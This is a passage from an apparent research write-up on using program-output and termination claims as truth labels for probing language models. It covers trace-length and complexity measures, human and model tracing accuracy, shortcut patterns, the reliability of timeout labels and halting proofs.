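        a, b, c, d = (b + d) % 10, (c + i) % 10, (a + b) % 10, (d + c) % 10
    return a, b, c, d
```

On the input (3, 1, 4, 2) it returns (4, 9, 8, 0). A researcher can make it harder by running more passes, putting the loop inside another loop, adding variables, replacing `% 10` with `% 1000`, or storing the digits as text. Each of these changes has its own measure:

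| Control | How to measure it | Value for g(3, 1, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Lines or bytecode operations that run | 14 lines, well over 100 operations |
| Nesting | Depth of loops and if-statements, or cyclomatic complexity | Depth 1, complexity 2 |
| Live variables | Most variables at any point whose values later code still needs | 5 |
| Size of values | Digits or elements in the largest value during the run | 2 digits |
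| String operations | String operations that run, and the lengths of the strings | 0 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a program. If a diagram of the program has $N$ blocks of code and $E$ possible moves between them, the complexity is $E - N + 2$. For ordinary code, this equals the number of decision points plus one. *CodeGlance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average complexity of 2.14 for the functions in CRUXEval.

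Trace lengths from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. A call to Python's `sorted` is one line even if it puts a million numbers in order. (Very long runs bring a further problem, since an observer may mistake them for endless ones.)

Cyclomatic complexity includes decisions that a particular run never reaches, so Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions that a program reaches while it runs. Models became less accurate as this number rose to three, but did somewhat better again on runs with six to 15 decisions. The overall correlation was weak (−0.13), and Gemini 3 Pro showed no decline. Wang and colleagues, who tested models from 2024 or earlier, found that measures of the run were more consistently related to accuracy than measures of the text. In programs with many functions, the number of functions in a chain of calls also matters. *Evaluating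 Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.61 between this number and success at predicting what loops do.

Large values and strings are poor ways to raise difficulty. Wang and colleagues removed items with large numbers from the parts of their benchmark they built themselves, because a model can follow the code correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. Strings are worse. Rahmani's experiments suggest that they can make a program much harder for the model, but they should make it hardly any harder for people, who see the individual characters.

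### How much of a program people can follow

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) measured how much of a program's state people can keep in mind. They recruited participants who could read simple Python and told them not to use pen and paper. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten assignments such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable. Participants remembered about seven of the ten on average, although five people averaged nine or more.

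In another experiment, participants worked through 11-line programs, seeing one line at a time. Almost every line added or subtracted the values of earlier variables. On average, participants made their first mistake at line 7.9. A mix-up between two variables could explain 53 of the 101 mistakes. These mix-ups tended to come late, at a median of line 7, while the other errors tended to come early and were probably arithmetic slips.

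People differ widely in how many variables they can keep in mind, and a reader can normally look back at the code, so seven is not a fixed limit. When Crichton and colleagues let participants return to any line, in about half of the attempts they started at the last line and worked backwards, looking up values as they needed them. A program with thirty variables is therefore easy if its output depends on only three of them. The programs in the experiments used only whole numbers, had no loops or if-statements, and never changed a variable's value. Programs without these restrictions may well be harder to keep in mind.

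Working out g(3, 1, 4, 2) is much easier on paper than mentally. Without paper, a person has to remember the four old digits while finding the four new ones, and do this six times. With paper, they can write one row of digits per pass and finish the 24 additions in a few minutes. Sixty passes would take 240 additions, and a mistake in any of them would probably make the answer wrong. According to *Using Tracing and Sketching to Solve Programming Problems*, students who write out a trace are more successful than those who don't, though this may be because careful students are more likely to write one.

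People can do badly at predicting the output of short programs, even with paper. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026), Nguyen, Le and colleagues gave 50 computer science undergraduates 75 minutes to answer 12 questions. The students had pencil and paper but could not search the web or run code. Each question showed a function based on an original of fewer than 15 lines. The students predicted 40.5% of the outputs correctly on the mostly unaltered functions.

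One function adds the three previous terms of a sequence to get the next. For an input of 14, the answer is 927, and only one of the twelve students who saw the function with its structure intact got it right. Writing out the terms takes only twelve additions, but most of the wrong answers were numbers such as 12, 15 or 3, so the students had probably guessed. Low scores in such a study can reflect a lack of time or effort as well as a lack of ability. Also, 14 of the 50 students had never used Python and 16 had never used JavaScript. A professional programmer who took the task seriously would do better.

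People rarely fail to predict what code will do when they can run it on a computer. In *Exploring 'reverse-tracing' Questions as a Means of Assessing the Tracing Skill*, Hassan and Zilles (2021) watched five introductory-course students make such predictions. The students scored between 33% and 100% on paper, and all scored 100% when they could run the code.

A dataset therefore has to specify what "unaided" means. It must forbid computers, because anyone who runs the program gets the same answer as the label. For the same reason, if a model represents "what people would say after running the code", these statements can't separate that feature from "true". The dataset can either allow or forbid paper. Allowing it sets a stricter standard, and items that meet that standard are too hard for both hasty and careful readers.

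Testing a sample of items on people is safer than inferring their difficulty from measurements of the programs. The testers should ask for the exact output, because guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right. If none of 60 independent answers is right, the true success rate is probably below 5%. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) lists several earlier output-prediction studies that can provide a starting point, including one in which 73 people gave 6,069 answers about 126 snippets of C.

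### Where people and models differ

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the functions from the student experiment to seven small language models. The four models trained to reason in steps tended to fail on the same items as the students, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. The other three showed almost no correlation. Items that are hard for people are therefore likely to be somewhat harder for reasoning models too, but correlations of this size leave many items on which they differ. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 63.8% of the time on the unaltered functions, compared with 40.5% for the students.

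Some program changes do not widen the gap between the students and the best model. Control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into blocks and adds code that selects which block runs next, lowered the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points and the best model's by 6.8.

Adding live variables looks more promising. People can hold only about seven values in memory, while a language model can refer back to everything in its prompt and its own output. When Le and colleagues had models retain an extra piece of information while tracing code, accuracy hardly changed. This is limited evidence, because one fixed item is much easier to retain than a dozen values that change on every pass.

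### Short and long runs of the same programs

For stronger models, the most detailed measurements come from the benchmark that Chen, Bucur and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 400 cases from 371 programs. Of these, 318 come from hard contest problems in LiveCodeBench, 22 from even harder contest problems, and 30 from textbook algorithms. The other 30 are different inputs to one routine from the NetworkX library.

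Every case has one input that leads to a shorter run and one that leads to a longer run. The model gets four tasks:

- predict the final output for the shorter run
- predict the final output for the longer run
- give the values of chosen variables at a set point inside a loop of the longer run
- give the values of the same variables just after that loop ends

Chen and colleagues tested four models without tools or code execution. They tested three of them with reasoning both on (at a high setting) and off, and the fourth only with reasoning on, which makes seven settings. These are the percentages of correct answers:

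| Model and reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

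(The percentages leave out 49 of the 11,200 planned answers, which never arrived. Of these, 47 were from GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off, and counting them as wrong would lower its scores by less than one point.)

With reasoning on, all four models were better at predicting the output of the longer run than the values just after the loop, even though the program has to go through those values to reach its output. This is partly because the question about values is stricter. It usually asks for several values in a set format, and all of them must be right. It may also be because the models sometimes find the output without following the run, for example by recognising the algorithm.

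Chen and colleagues also compared the answers to the shorter and longer runs of each Python program, which gave 2,397 pairs. In 528 pairs, a model was right only on the shorter run, and in 147 it was right only on the longer one. The imbalance comes mostly from the settings with reasoning on, where the counts were 339 and 26. With reasoning off, they were 189 and 121. Perhaps a model that cannot write out steps depends more on whether the output is easy to guess, which it can be even for a longer run.

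Chen and colleagues warn that these comparisons do not isolate the effect of trace length, because a different input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. When they adjusted for the type of task, the model setting and the amount of program state, each doubling of the trace length multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11), which is compatible with no effect.

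The amount of state did not predict errors clearly either. If $|S_t|$ is the size of the program state at step $t$, the peak is the largest $|S_t|$ in the run, and the total load is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

Doubling the peak multiplied the odds of an error by 1.02 (interval 0.96 to 1.09), and adding $L$ to the analysis showed no evidence that a higher load leads to more errors. The three measures are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Cyclomatic complexity had no consistent link with errors within tasks. A researcher therefore can't set the difficulty for a model by picking a value of any of these measures, and has to test the model on the programs.

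A generator can vary one property of a program at a time, which is difficult with contest programs. The function `g` can run for 6, 12 or 60 passes without any change to its branches, the size of its values or the form of its output. If a model gets each pass right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 6 passes correctly 94% of the time and 60 passes 55% of the time. Measured accuracy that stays well above these rates as the number of passes grows would suggest that the model has found a shortcut.

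Runs of real software can easily be too hard for a model. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) uses questions about existing Python projects. In the median question, the program makes 603 function calls and executes nearly 4,000 lines, not counting code in outside libraries. GPT-5.4 answered 37.7% of the questions correctly, with scores between 12.5% and 65% on individual projects.

### A thousand passes and a two-step answer

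One of the cases from Chen and colleagues, called abc310_e, shows how little trace length can say about difficulty. With shorter code and different variable names, its main loop is:

```python
zeros = ones = total = 0
for ch in s:
    if ch == "0": zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else: zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

The program reads a string of 0s and 1s. For every unbroken stretch of the string, it combines the digits from left to right with a rule that gives 0 if both digits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. At each character, `zeros` and `ones` count the stretches ending there that come out as 0 and as 1, and `total` adds up the values of `ones`. For the short input, `00110`, the total is 9. The long input is "01" written 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times, and the total is 251,502.

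Nobody has to follow 1,002 passes to find this number. After one, two, three and four copies of "01", the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20, which is 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 5. The pattern continues for a simple reason. At the "0" in copy number $j$, `ones` becomes the number of stretches that end one character earlier, which is $2j-2$. At the "1" that follows, `ones` is always 2. Copy number $j$ therefore adds $2j$ to the total, and after $k$ copies the total is

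$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} 2j = k(k+1)$$

For $k = 501$ this is 501 × 502 = 251,502. The value inside the loop also has a shortcut. After 501 passes, the program has read 250 full copies and one more "0", so the total is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250, as Chen and colleagues report.

The sequence that reaches 927 in the student experiment has a similar shortcut. A function that calls itself three times for every new term makes 3,313 calls for an input of 14, while a person with a pencil needs twelve additions.

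An item with a shortcut is still useful for truth labels, because the label is correct however the model found the answer. A shortcut that only the model finds makes the item more useful, because it keeps the answer within the model's reach while people still fail. The problem with abc310_e is that a person with pencil and paper could also notice the pattern.

Replacing the regular input with a random string of 1,002 characters would remove this pattern. To look for others, the researcher can record the program state after every pass and check whether it repeats. If each state depends only on the previous one, a loop repeats once it returns to an earlier state. With $N$ possible states, an update rule that behaves like a random one first returns to an earlier state after about $\sqrt{\pi N/2}$ passes on average. For three-digit numbers this is about 40 passes, so a thousand passes produce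 only a few dozen different values. The function that squares a number, adds one and keeps the last three digits repeats even sooner. Including the pass number in the update, as `g` does with `i`, makes early repetition less likely. A check for repeated states would not catch abc310_e, because its total keeps growing, but its rule is visible in the amounts added by successive copies (2, 4, 6, 8).

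### What the model has worked out before it writes anything

Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% correctly with reasoning on and 25.2% with it off. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 39.4% to 6.3%. Many answers that a model can reach by writing out steps may therefore be missing from its activations at the end of the statement, where a probe normally reads.

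GPT-5.6 Sol's score with reasoning off may be too optimistic a guide. Its "off" setting is the lowest level of reasoning the provider offers, while the other two models had reasoning fully switched off. Researchers outside OpenAI also can't read GPT-5.6 Sol's activations. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen usually release their models for download, so those models' scores are a better guide for outside researchers.

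The gap probably arises because a language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes something. Once it writes an intermediate result, it can read it and continue from there. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to estimate this limit, measured as the longest chain of computation that does not go through readable text. In `g`, each pass depends on the one before, so adding passes should eventually exceed what a model can do internally. When Le and colleagues restricted how much their models could write, they saw a similar effect, with the accuracy of the best reasoning models collapsing.

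A feature for "true" performs at chance on outputs the model has not worked out. If the model has worked out a share $a$ of the outputs, the feature's accuracy is $(1+a)/2$, by the same calculation as for memorised items. Using the scores for longer runs as estimates of $a$ gives an accuracy of 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off and 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A researcher who saw 57% might discard the feature, even though it was right whenever the model had worked out the output. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because judging a proposed output can be easier than producing one. For example, $k(k+1)$ is always even, so a model that had worked out only this could reject the odd number 251,503.

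One solution is to use programs that the model can solve with reasoning off. These tend to have few dependent steps, which makes them easier for people as well. Programs with many independent parts might help, such as forty separate comparisons that all affect the output. A model can process many tokens in parallel, while a person has to make the comparisons one by one. But such a program is more tedious than difficult, and a patient person could still get it right. It is an open question whether there are enough programs that people get wrong but a model without reasoning gets right, and the answer will depend on the model.

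Another solution is to let the model write out its reasoning, then show it the statement again and read the activations there. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 93.0% and 77.0% suggest that a strong model would then have worked out most of the outputs. However, the reasoning introduces a new truth-like feature, "what the text above concludes". This feature agrees with "true" whenever the reasoning is correct, just as "what the training text said" agrees with "true" on memorised items. Putting an error into the reasoning would make "what the text above concludes" conflict with "true", but the model might then have no correct answer of its own for a "true" feature to reflect.

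Items that a model solves only with reasoning on can still serve as a control. Before the model writes anything, no feature should predict their labels much better than chance. If a probe finds one that does, it has probably picked up a surface clue in the statements, or the model had worked out more than its answers suggested.

### Selecting items by the model's own accuracy

Keeping only the items the model answers correctly keeps them within its reach, but it creates several biases. The most serious affects which feature the labels pick out. If the model's answers are consistent, "what this model would answer" is also a truth-like feature, and the labels can't separate it from "true" because the two agree on every item kept.

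If a researcher keeps only the programs a model answers correctly, some of those answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose the model knows the output for 30% of the programs and guesses on the rest. On true-or-false questions, it gets 65% right, and more than half of its correct answers (35 out of 65) are lucky guesses. If the researcher instead asks for the exact output and a guess succeeds 2% of the time, only about 4% of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Repeating a true-or-false question helps filter out lucky guesses only if the guesses vary, and a model may guess the same way every time.

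A model that gets an item wrong once may still be able to get it right. Maimon and colleagues had Meta's official release of the Code World Model predict the outputs of its own contest solutions. At least one of five attempts was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for a single attempt.

Selecting items by accuracy also favours those with shortcuts. A model is more likely to get abc310_e right on "01" repeated 501 times than on a random string, so the regular input would be selected more often, even though a person might also be able to solve it. The selected items therefore need to go through the human test again. Selection can also change the mix of outputs, so the false outputs should come from the programs that remain.

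The length of the model's written reasoning can indicate how difficult a question is without relying on the labels. Le and colleagues found that questions with longer reasoning tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.52). The models were right between 20% and 28% of the time in the third of questions with the longest reasoning, compared with 43% to 54% in the third with the shortest. Dropping the questions with the longest reasoning would remove many that are too hard for the model, without checking which answers are correct, but it would also remove some of the questions that are hardest for people.

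Selecting a level of difficulty avoids most of these biases. A researcher could write several hundred functions similar to `g` with different update rules, run them for 6, 12, 24 and 60 passes, and test both people and the model on a sample at each level. The researcher would then choose a level at which people nearly always fail and the model is right about nine times in ten, and generate a new batch at that level. Every item in the batch should be kept, including those the model gets wrong, because they are the ones on which "true" and "what this model would answer" can differ. The researcher has to find the level again for each model and reasoning setting, since training on execution can greatly extend how far a model can follow a program.

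## Termination claims and timeouts as labels

A program that times out yields no statement about its output, but it might yield one about termination, such as "this program never halts on this input". Running the program is not always enough to label such a claim, because an interpreter can't reach the end of an endless run. People can't either, even with pencil and paper, which is why these claims look attractive as truth data.

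Consider this function:

```python
def h(n):
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz program repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when it reaches 1. From 26 it stops after 10 passes through the loop, and from 27 after 111. From 0 it never stops, because half of 0 is 0. The Collatz conjecture, a long-standing open problem, is that the program stops from every positive whole number.

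### Three claims about halting

A run that stops proves that the program halts on that input. A run that someone cuts off proves only that it exceeded the limit. Anyone who stopped h(27) after 100 passes would know that it takes more than 100, and could easily conclude that it runs forever. How much this matters depends on what the statement claims:

| Claim | What proves it true | What proves it false |
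|---|---|---|
| The program halts within N steps on this input | A run of at most N steps | A run of N steps |
| The program halts on this input | A run that stops | A mathematical argument |
| The program halts on every input | A mathematical argument | A mathematical argument about one input |

(If there are only finitely many inputs, running the program on each of them can also prove the last claim true. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which is few enough to try.)

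In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly label claims that a program halts or never halts in every case. If a tester could always return the right answer, someone could write a program that gives its own text to the tester, loops forever if the tester returns "halts", and stops at once if it returns "never halts". Either answer would be wrong for this program.

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, points out that every halting tester fails on infinitely many programs, but that any particular program can be handled by some tester, since one can add the right answer for it by hand. A researcher who labels a finite set of programs can therefore hope to label all of them correctly, but can't count on a single method to do it.

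### Step budgets

Of the three claims, only the one with a limit of N steps can always be settled by running the program. A limit in seconds is less suitable because the same run may take 4.9 seconds on one computer and 5.1 on another, so a five-second limit would give the same claim different labels.

A claim that a program finishes within some number of steps has to define a step. Python can report every line or bytecode operation it executes, but bytecode differs between versions and the number of lines depends on how the code is laid out. Passes through a named loop are easier to count. For example, "the loop in h(27) finishes within 111 passes" is true, and the same statement with 110 is false. The researcher also needs a generous time limit, because a single step such as `10 ** 10 ** 10` can run for a very long time. If the program hits that limit before it finishes or uses up its step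 budget, the item has no label and the researcher should drop it.

The limit N can become a surface clue, since claims with a small N tend to be false and those with a large N tend to be true. The remedy for output claims, pairing inputs and exchanging their outputs, cannot work here because a claim that is true for one limit is also true for every higher limit. The researcher can instead use the same N throughout and give each program one input on which it finishes in time and one on which it does not. With N = 50, "h(26) finishes within 50 passes" is true and "h(27) finishes within 50 passes" is false, and the size of the input is little help in guessing which is which.

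### How often a timeout label is wrong

A timeout label is the label "does not terminate" given to a program because it was still running at the limit. To find how often it is wrong, let $p$ be the share of programs that never halt and $q$ the share of the halting programs that outlast the limit. All the programs that never halt receive a timeout label, which is correct. The late halters, a share $(1-p)q$ of all programs, receive one as well, and for them it is wrong. The wrong share of timeout labels is therefore

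$$\frac{(1-p)q}{(1-p)q+p}$$

| Share that never halts | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| p = 0.2 | 3.8% | 16.7% | 44.4% |
| p = 0.002 | 83.3% | 96.1% | 99.0% |

The bottom row is closer to real software than the others. *CWM* cites an estimate that real systems contain hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every non-terminating one. If one program in 500 never halts and 99% of the others finish within the time limit, most of the programs labeled non-terminating because they timed out would eventually halt.

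The middle row shows the effect of selecting difficult programs. In an ordinary collection, perhaps 1% of halting programs outlast the limit. A researcher who wants programs that people can't follow may select for long runs, which could raise $q$ to 20% and the wrong share from 3.8% to 44.4%. To keep the wrong share below 1% with $p$ = 0.2, no more than about one halting program in 400 may outlast the limit.

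These errors are more harmful than the same number of random ones because they all favour a different feature, whether a program runs for longer than the time limit. Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of "terminates" and "does not terminate" labels, and 44% of the latter are wrong. A feature that perfectly tracks whether programs halt would agree with only 78% of the labels, while one that tracks whether they exceed the limit would agree with all of them. If the researcher chose the feature that best matched the labels, they would select the one for running time instead of the one for termination.

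Nobody can measure $q$ directly, because that requires knowing which of the unfinished programs halt. But a researcher can find a lower bound by giving the unfinished runs ten times as long and counting how many halt. If 30 out of 1,000 do, at least 3% of the timeout labels were wrong, and the true figure may be much higher.

### Two datasets that used timeouts

Alon and David (2022), in *Using Graph Neural Networks for Program Termination*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a program terminates. They wanted to help programmers find bugs and did not claim to give guarantees. Few programs come with termination labels, so they generated 950 programs in C and 950 in Python, and ran each on many automatically generated inputs. If at least one run reached a predefined timeout, they labelled the program non-terminating. They kept equal numbers of programs with each label.

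When the claim is that a program terminates on every input, both the true and false labels can be wrong. A program that loops forever on only one input in four billion will probably be labeled as terminating, because the tests are unlikely to include that input. Testing more inputs also makes it more likely that a slow program that does terminate will reach the timeout and be labeled as non-terminating.

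Some evidence suggests that the errors did little damage in this case. Alon and David also tested their network on C programs that were already labelled, 249 from a software verification competition and 150 from a termination competition. The better version of the network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the first set and about 0.92 on the second, almost the same as on C programs that Alon and David had labelled themselves. If most of their timeout labels had been wrong, the network would probably have done worse on the competition programs.

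One of their examples contains a loop whose label depends on the kind of number it uses:

```python
while c > d:
    d -= 2
```

Python integers have no lower limit, so once `c` is greater than `d`, subtracting from `d` keeps it smaller than `c` and the loop never ends. Machine integers have a fixed number of bits, and a value that falls below the minimum wraps round to the top of the range. Alon and David note that the loop ends in that case, because `d` eventually becomes larger than `c`.

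With 32 bits, starting from `c` = 1 and `d` = 0, this takes about 1.07 billion passes, which a compiled program can do in about a second. With 64 bits it takes $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ passes, or 146 years at a billion passes per second. A timeout of five seconds would therefore give the right label for Python and for 32-bit integers, and the wrong one for 64-bit integers. (There are exceptions. If `c` is the largest possible number and `d` is even, `d` wraps round to one less than `c` and the loop runs forever. In C the result of such an overflow is undefined for ordinary signed integers, so the statement should name a language like Java, which defines it.)

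*CWM* uses timeouts more cautiously in a test called HaltEval-prelim. A language model translated C programs with termination labels from two public collections into Python. The test keeps 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating programs whose labels were confirmed by hand after translation. The model under test must say whether each program terminates and, if it doesn't, name an input on which it runs forever. That input is checked by running the program on it for five seconds.

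A model gets credit for a timeout only if the program was also originally labeled non-terminating. If a program terminates after 7.5 million years, a model that calls it non-terminating gets no credit, even though the run exceeds the limit. The remaining error occurs when a program runs forever on some inputs and for a long time on others. A model that names one of the slow inputs still gets credit, so scores can be too high but never too low.

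With written reasoning, Meta's Code World Model and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both scored about 0.94 on judging termination. When they had to answer directly, they scored 0.37 and 0.49. Always answering "terminates" would score 0.5, but scores below that do not show that the models did worse than guessing, because a "does not terminate" answer counts as correct only if the model also gives a suitable input. The direct scores suggest that a model often has not worked out whether a program halts before it starts writing, so a probe that reads its activations at that point may find no answer, as with program outputs. The team had expected termination to be harder to judge and warns that the programs are small and self-contained.

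### Proofs that a run never ends

A researcher can sometimes replace the timeout with a proof that the program never halts. The easiest proof is to show that the program repeats a state. If nothing outside the program, such as a clock or a random number, affects the run, then a program that returns to exactly the same state, including its position in the code and any unfinished function calls, will repeat the same steps forever. For example, from −5 the function `h` goes through −14, −7, −20 and −10 and returns to −5 after five passes, which proves that h(−5) runs forever.

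Valmari describes a three-way tester that runs the program up to a limit and returns "yes" if the run stops, "no" if a state repeats and "I don't know" otherwise. The tester can detect a repeat without storing all the states by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and comparing their states after every step. If the run has entered a cycle, their states will eventually match.

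Repeated states also make it easy to generate matched pairs. The function in the introduction that squares a number, adds one and keeps the last three digits can be turned into a loop with a target:

```python
def r(t, x=7):
    while x != t: x = (x * x + 1) % 1000
```

Starting from 7, `x` becomes 50, 501, 2, 5, 26, 677, 330, 901, 802 and 205, and then 26 again. r(802) therefore halts after nine passes and r(803) never halts, and eleven passes prove both. Any loop of this kind has at most 1,000 states, so it must stop or repeat within 1,000 passes, which is always enough to determine whether it halts.

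A run can go on forever without repeating a state, as the loop `d -= 2` does in Python. A recurrent set can prove that such a run never ends. It is a set of states from which the loop always continues and every pass leads back into the set. For this loop, the set of all states with `c` greater than `d` is recurrent, because the loop condition holds in every such state and lowering `d` keeps `c` greater than `d`. With machine integers, the proof correctly fails because the pass that wraps `d` around leads out of the set.

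To prove that a program halts on every input, one can look for a ranking function, which assigns each state a value from a well-ordered set, one in which no sequence can keep falling forever. The non-negative whole numbers are the usual choice. The value must fall with every pass. Another loop in Alon and David's example is

```python
while a > 0:
    a -= 2
```

As long as the loop continues, `a` is a positive whole number, and each pass lowers it by two. A positive whole number can't keep falling by two forever, so the loop ends from any starting value. Nobody has found a ranking function for `h` on the positive numbers, and finding one would prove the Collatz conjecture.

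Checking a ranking function is often routine, even when finding one is difficult. Alon and David describe earlier work in which a neural network proposes the function and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks it. A wrong proposal fails the check, so the network's mistakes don't lead to wrong labels. However, some checks need extra facts about the program or lead to formulas that no general procedure can decide.

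A researcher who uses only proofs has to leave out programs without a known proof. The labels are right, but the sample is biased because the programs that remain run forever for reasons that are easy to prove. A probe might learn to recognise those reasons. Pairs such as r(802) and r(803) are safer because their text is almost identical.

### When a language model supplies the proof

Language models have become good at judging whether programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested five models on all 2,328 C programs in the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, the International Competition on Software Verification. Half the programs are longer than about 6,000 tokens. Each has an expected answer for whether it halts on all inputs, and the answer is no for 34.4% of them.

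Sultan and colleagues report separate F1 scores for terminating and non-terminating programs. Each score combines precision (the share of a model's verdicts of that kind that are right) with recall (the share of programs of that kind that it identifies). GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scored 0.98 on terminating programs and 0.97 on non-terminating ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

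The competition also requires a witness for every verdict of non-termination, which is a graph of program states and the steps between them, with a cycle that the program can follow forever. A separate program, the validator, checks whether such an infinite run is possible. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts came with a witness that passed, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.6% for the Code World Model. GPT-5's witnesses all had the right format, so those that failed must have had the wrong content.

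Some of the difficulty may come from the type of witness. Sultan and colleagues also asked models for a divergence precondition, a formula that describes exactly which inputs make a program run forever. For 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right formula in 87% of attempts and a valid graph in 80%. For 40 other programs, whose conditions contained products and squares, 76.7% of its formulas were right. In most failures, the formula either left out a condition that the program checks before the loop or covered only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

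A correct precondition is very useful for labelling, because it settles every input at once. Alon and David's example has an outer loop that reduces to

```python
while a > b:
    a = 2
```

The loop runs forever exactly when `a` is greater than `b` and `b` is less than 2. It never stops from (5, 1) but stops after one pass from (5, 3). The formula can therefore be used to label any number of pairs of nearly identical inputs. However, Sultan and colleagues judged the models' formulas by whether they were logically equivalent to formulas that people had written. Making the labels independent of human judgement requires a proof that the formula is correct.

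Given the high F1 scores, a strong model's verdicts would probably contain fewer errors than timeout labels on long-running programs. They are least reliable on the hardest items, since all the models scored lower on longer programs and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. A researcher who used these verdicts as labels also could not separate "true" from "what a strong model would answer". A validated witness avoids this second problem because its correctness does not depend on who proposed it. If the researcher kept only the programs for which GPT-5 supplied such a witness, about 330 of the roughly 800 non-terminating programs would remain.

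When a model predicted that a program terminates, it did not have to supply a proof. Sultan and colleagues checked these predictions only against the expected answers, so the study does not show how often a model could prove that a program halts on every input.

### Can waiting long enough make a timeout safe?

The title of Calude and Stay's paper *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* suggests that a sufficiently long timeout could be nearly as good as a proof. Their main theorem seems at first to support this. For any chosen probability of error, such as one in a thousand, they can calculate a time after which a program still running has less than that chance of ever halting.

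For their theorem, Calude and Stay assume a probability distribution over running times for which a computer can calculate how much probability lies beyond any given time. Because the probabilities add up to one, less than a thousandth lies beyond some time, and the theorem gives that time. The assumed distribution makes $q$ in the noise formula small, but they do not measure $q$ for real programs. For one distribution they construct, waiting $k$ steps plus a constant that does not depend on program length is enough to keep the error below $2^{-k}$. No limit that is independent of program length could be safe for programs in general, because longer programs can run longer before they halt.

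A small example in their paper shows how far real frequencies can be from this. A simple machine has eight programs of three bits each. Two halt at time 1, four more halt at times 8, 14, 15 and 16, and the remaining two never halt. A timeout at time 5 would label six programs non-terminating, four of them wrongly. The formula gives the same result, with $p$ = 2/8 and $q$ = 4/6.

Calude and Stay defend their assumption with a second argument that does not need the postulated distribution. If a program of $N$ bits halts at time $t$, then the program plus an instruction to count its steps describes $t$ in only slightly more than $N$ bits. Few large numbers have a description that short, so the program can halt at only a few of the large times. They calculate a threshold, roughly $2^{2N}$ or more, beyond which the possible halting times become very sparse.

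But many programs could halt late even though late halting times are sparse. There are at most $2^N$ programs of $N$ bits, so they have at most $2^N$ distinct halting times, however late those are. Every unfinished program could still halt at one of these rare times. The threshold is also too high to reach in practice. For programs of a hundred bits, the length of about twelve characters of ordinary text, it exceeds $10^{60}$ steps. Calude and Stay call such computations hopeless for most interesting mathematical conjectures.

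Other results suggest that no general rule for setting a timeout will do much better. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) studies how long one must wait until all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to some length have stopped. It describes the answer with the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. It also shows that, for the kind of programming language it considers, the fraction of programs that halt does not converge as longer programs are included. So $p$ and $q$ have no natural values, because they depend on the language and on how someone chose the programs.

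Valmari's survey gives examples of how much the language matters. In one, a version of C++ is defined so that a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Nearly all long programs then halt at once, and a tester can recognise them just by checking for the spaces. A more natural example is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, whose tape ends on the left. Almost all large machines with randomly chosen rules fall off the end before they halt or return to an earlier internal state, so a tester can recognise nearly all of them. Program generators can produce the same effect. If nearly all generated programs halt at once for trivial reasons, timeouts will seldom give wrong labels, but the statements will be of little use.

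### Exact cutoffs from busy beaver proofs

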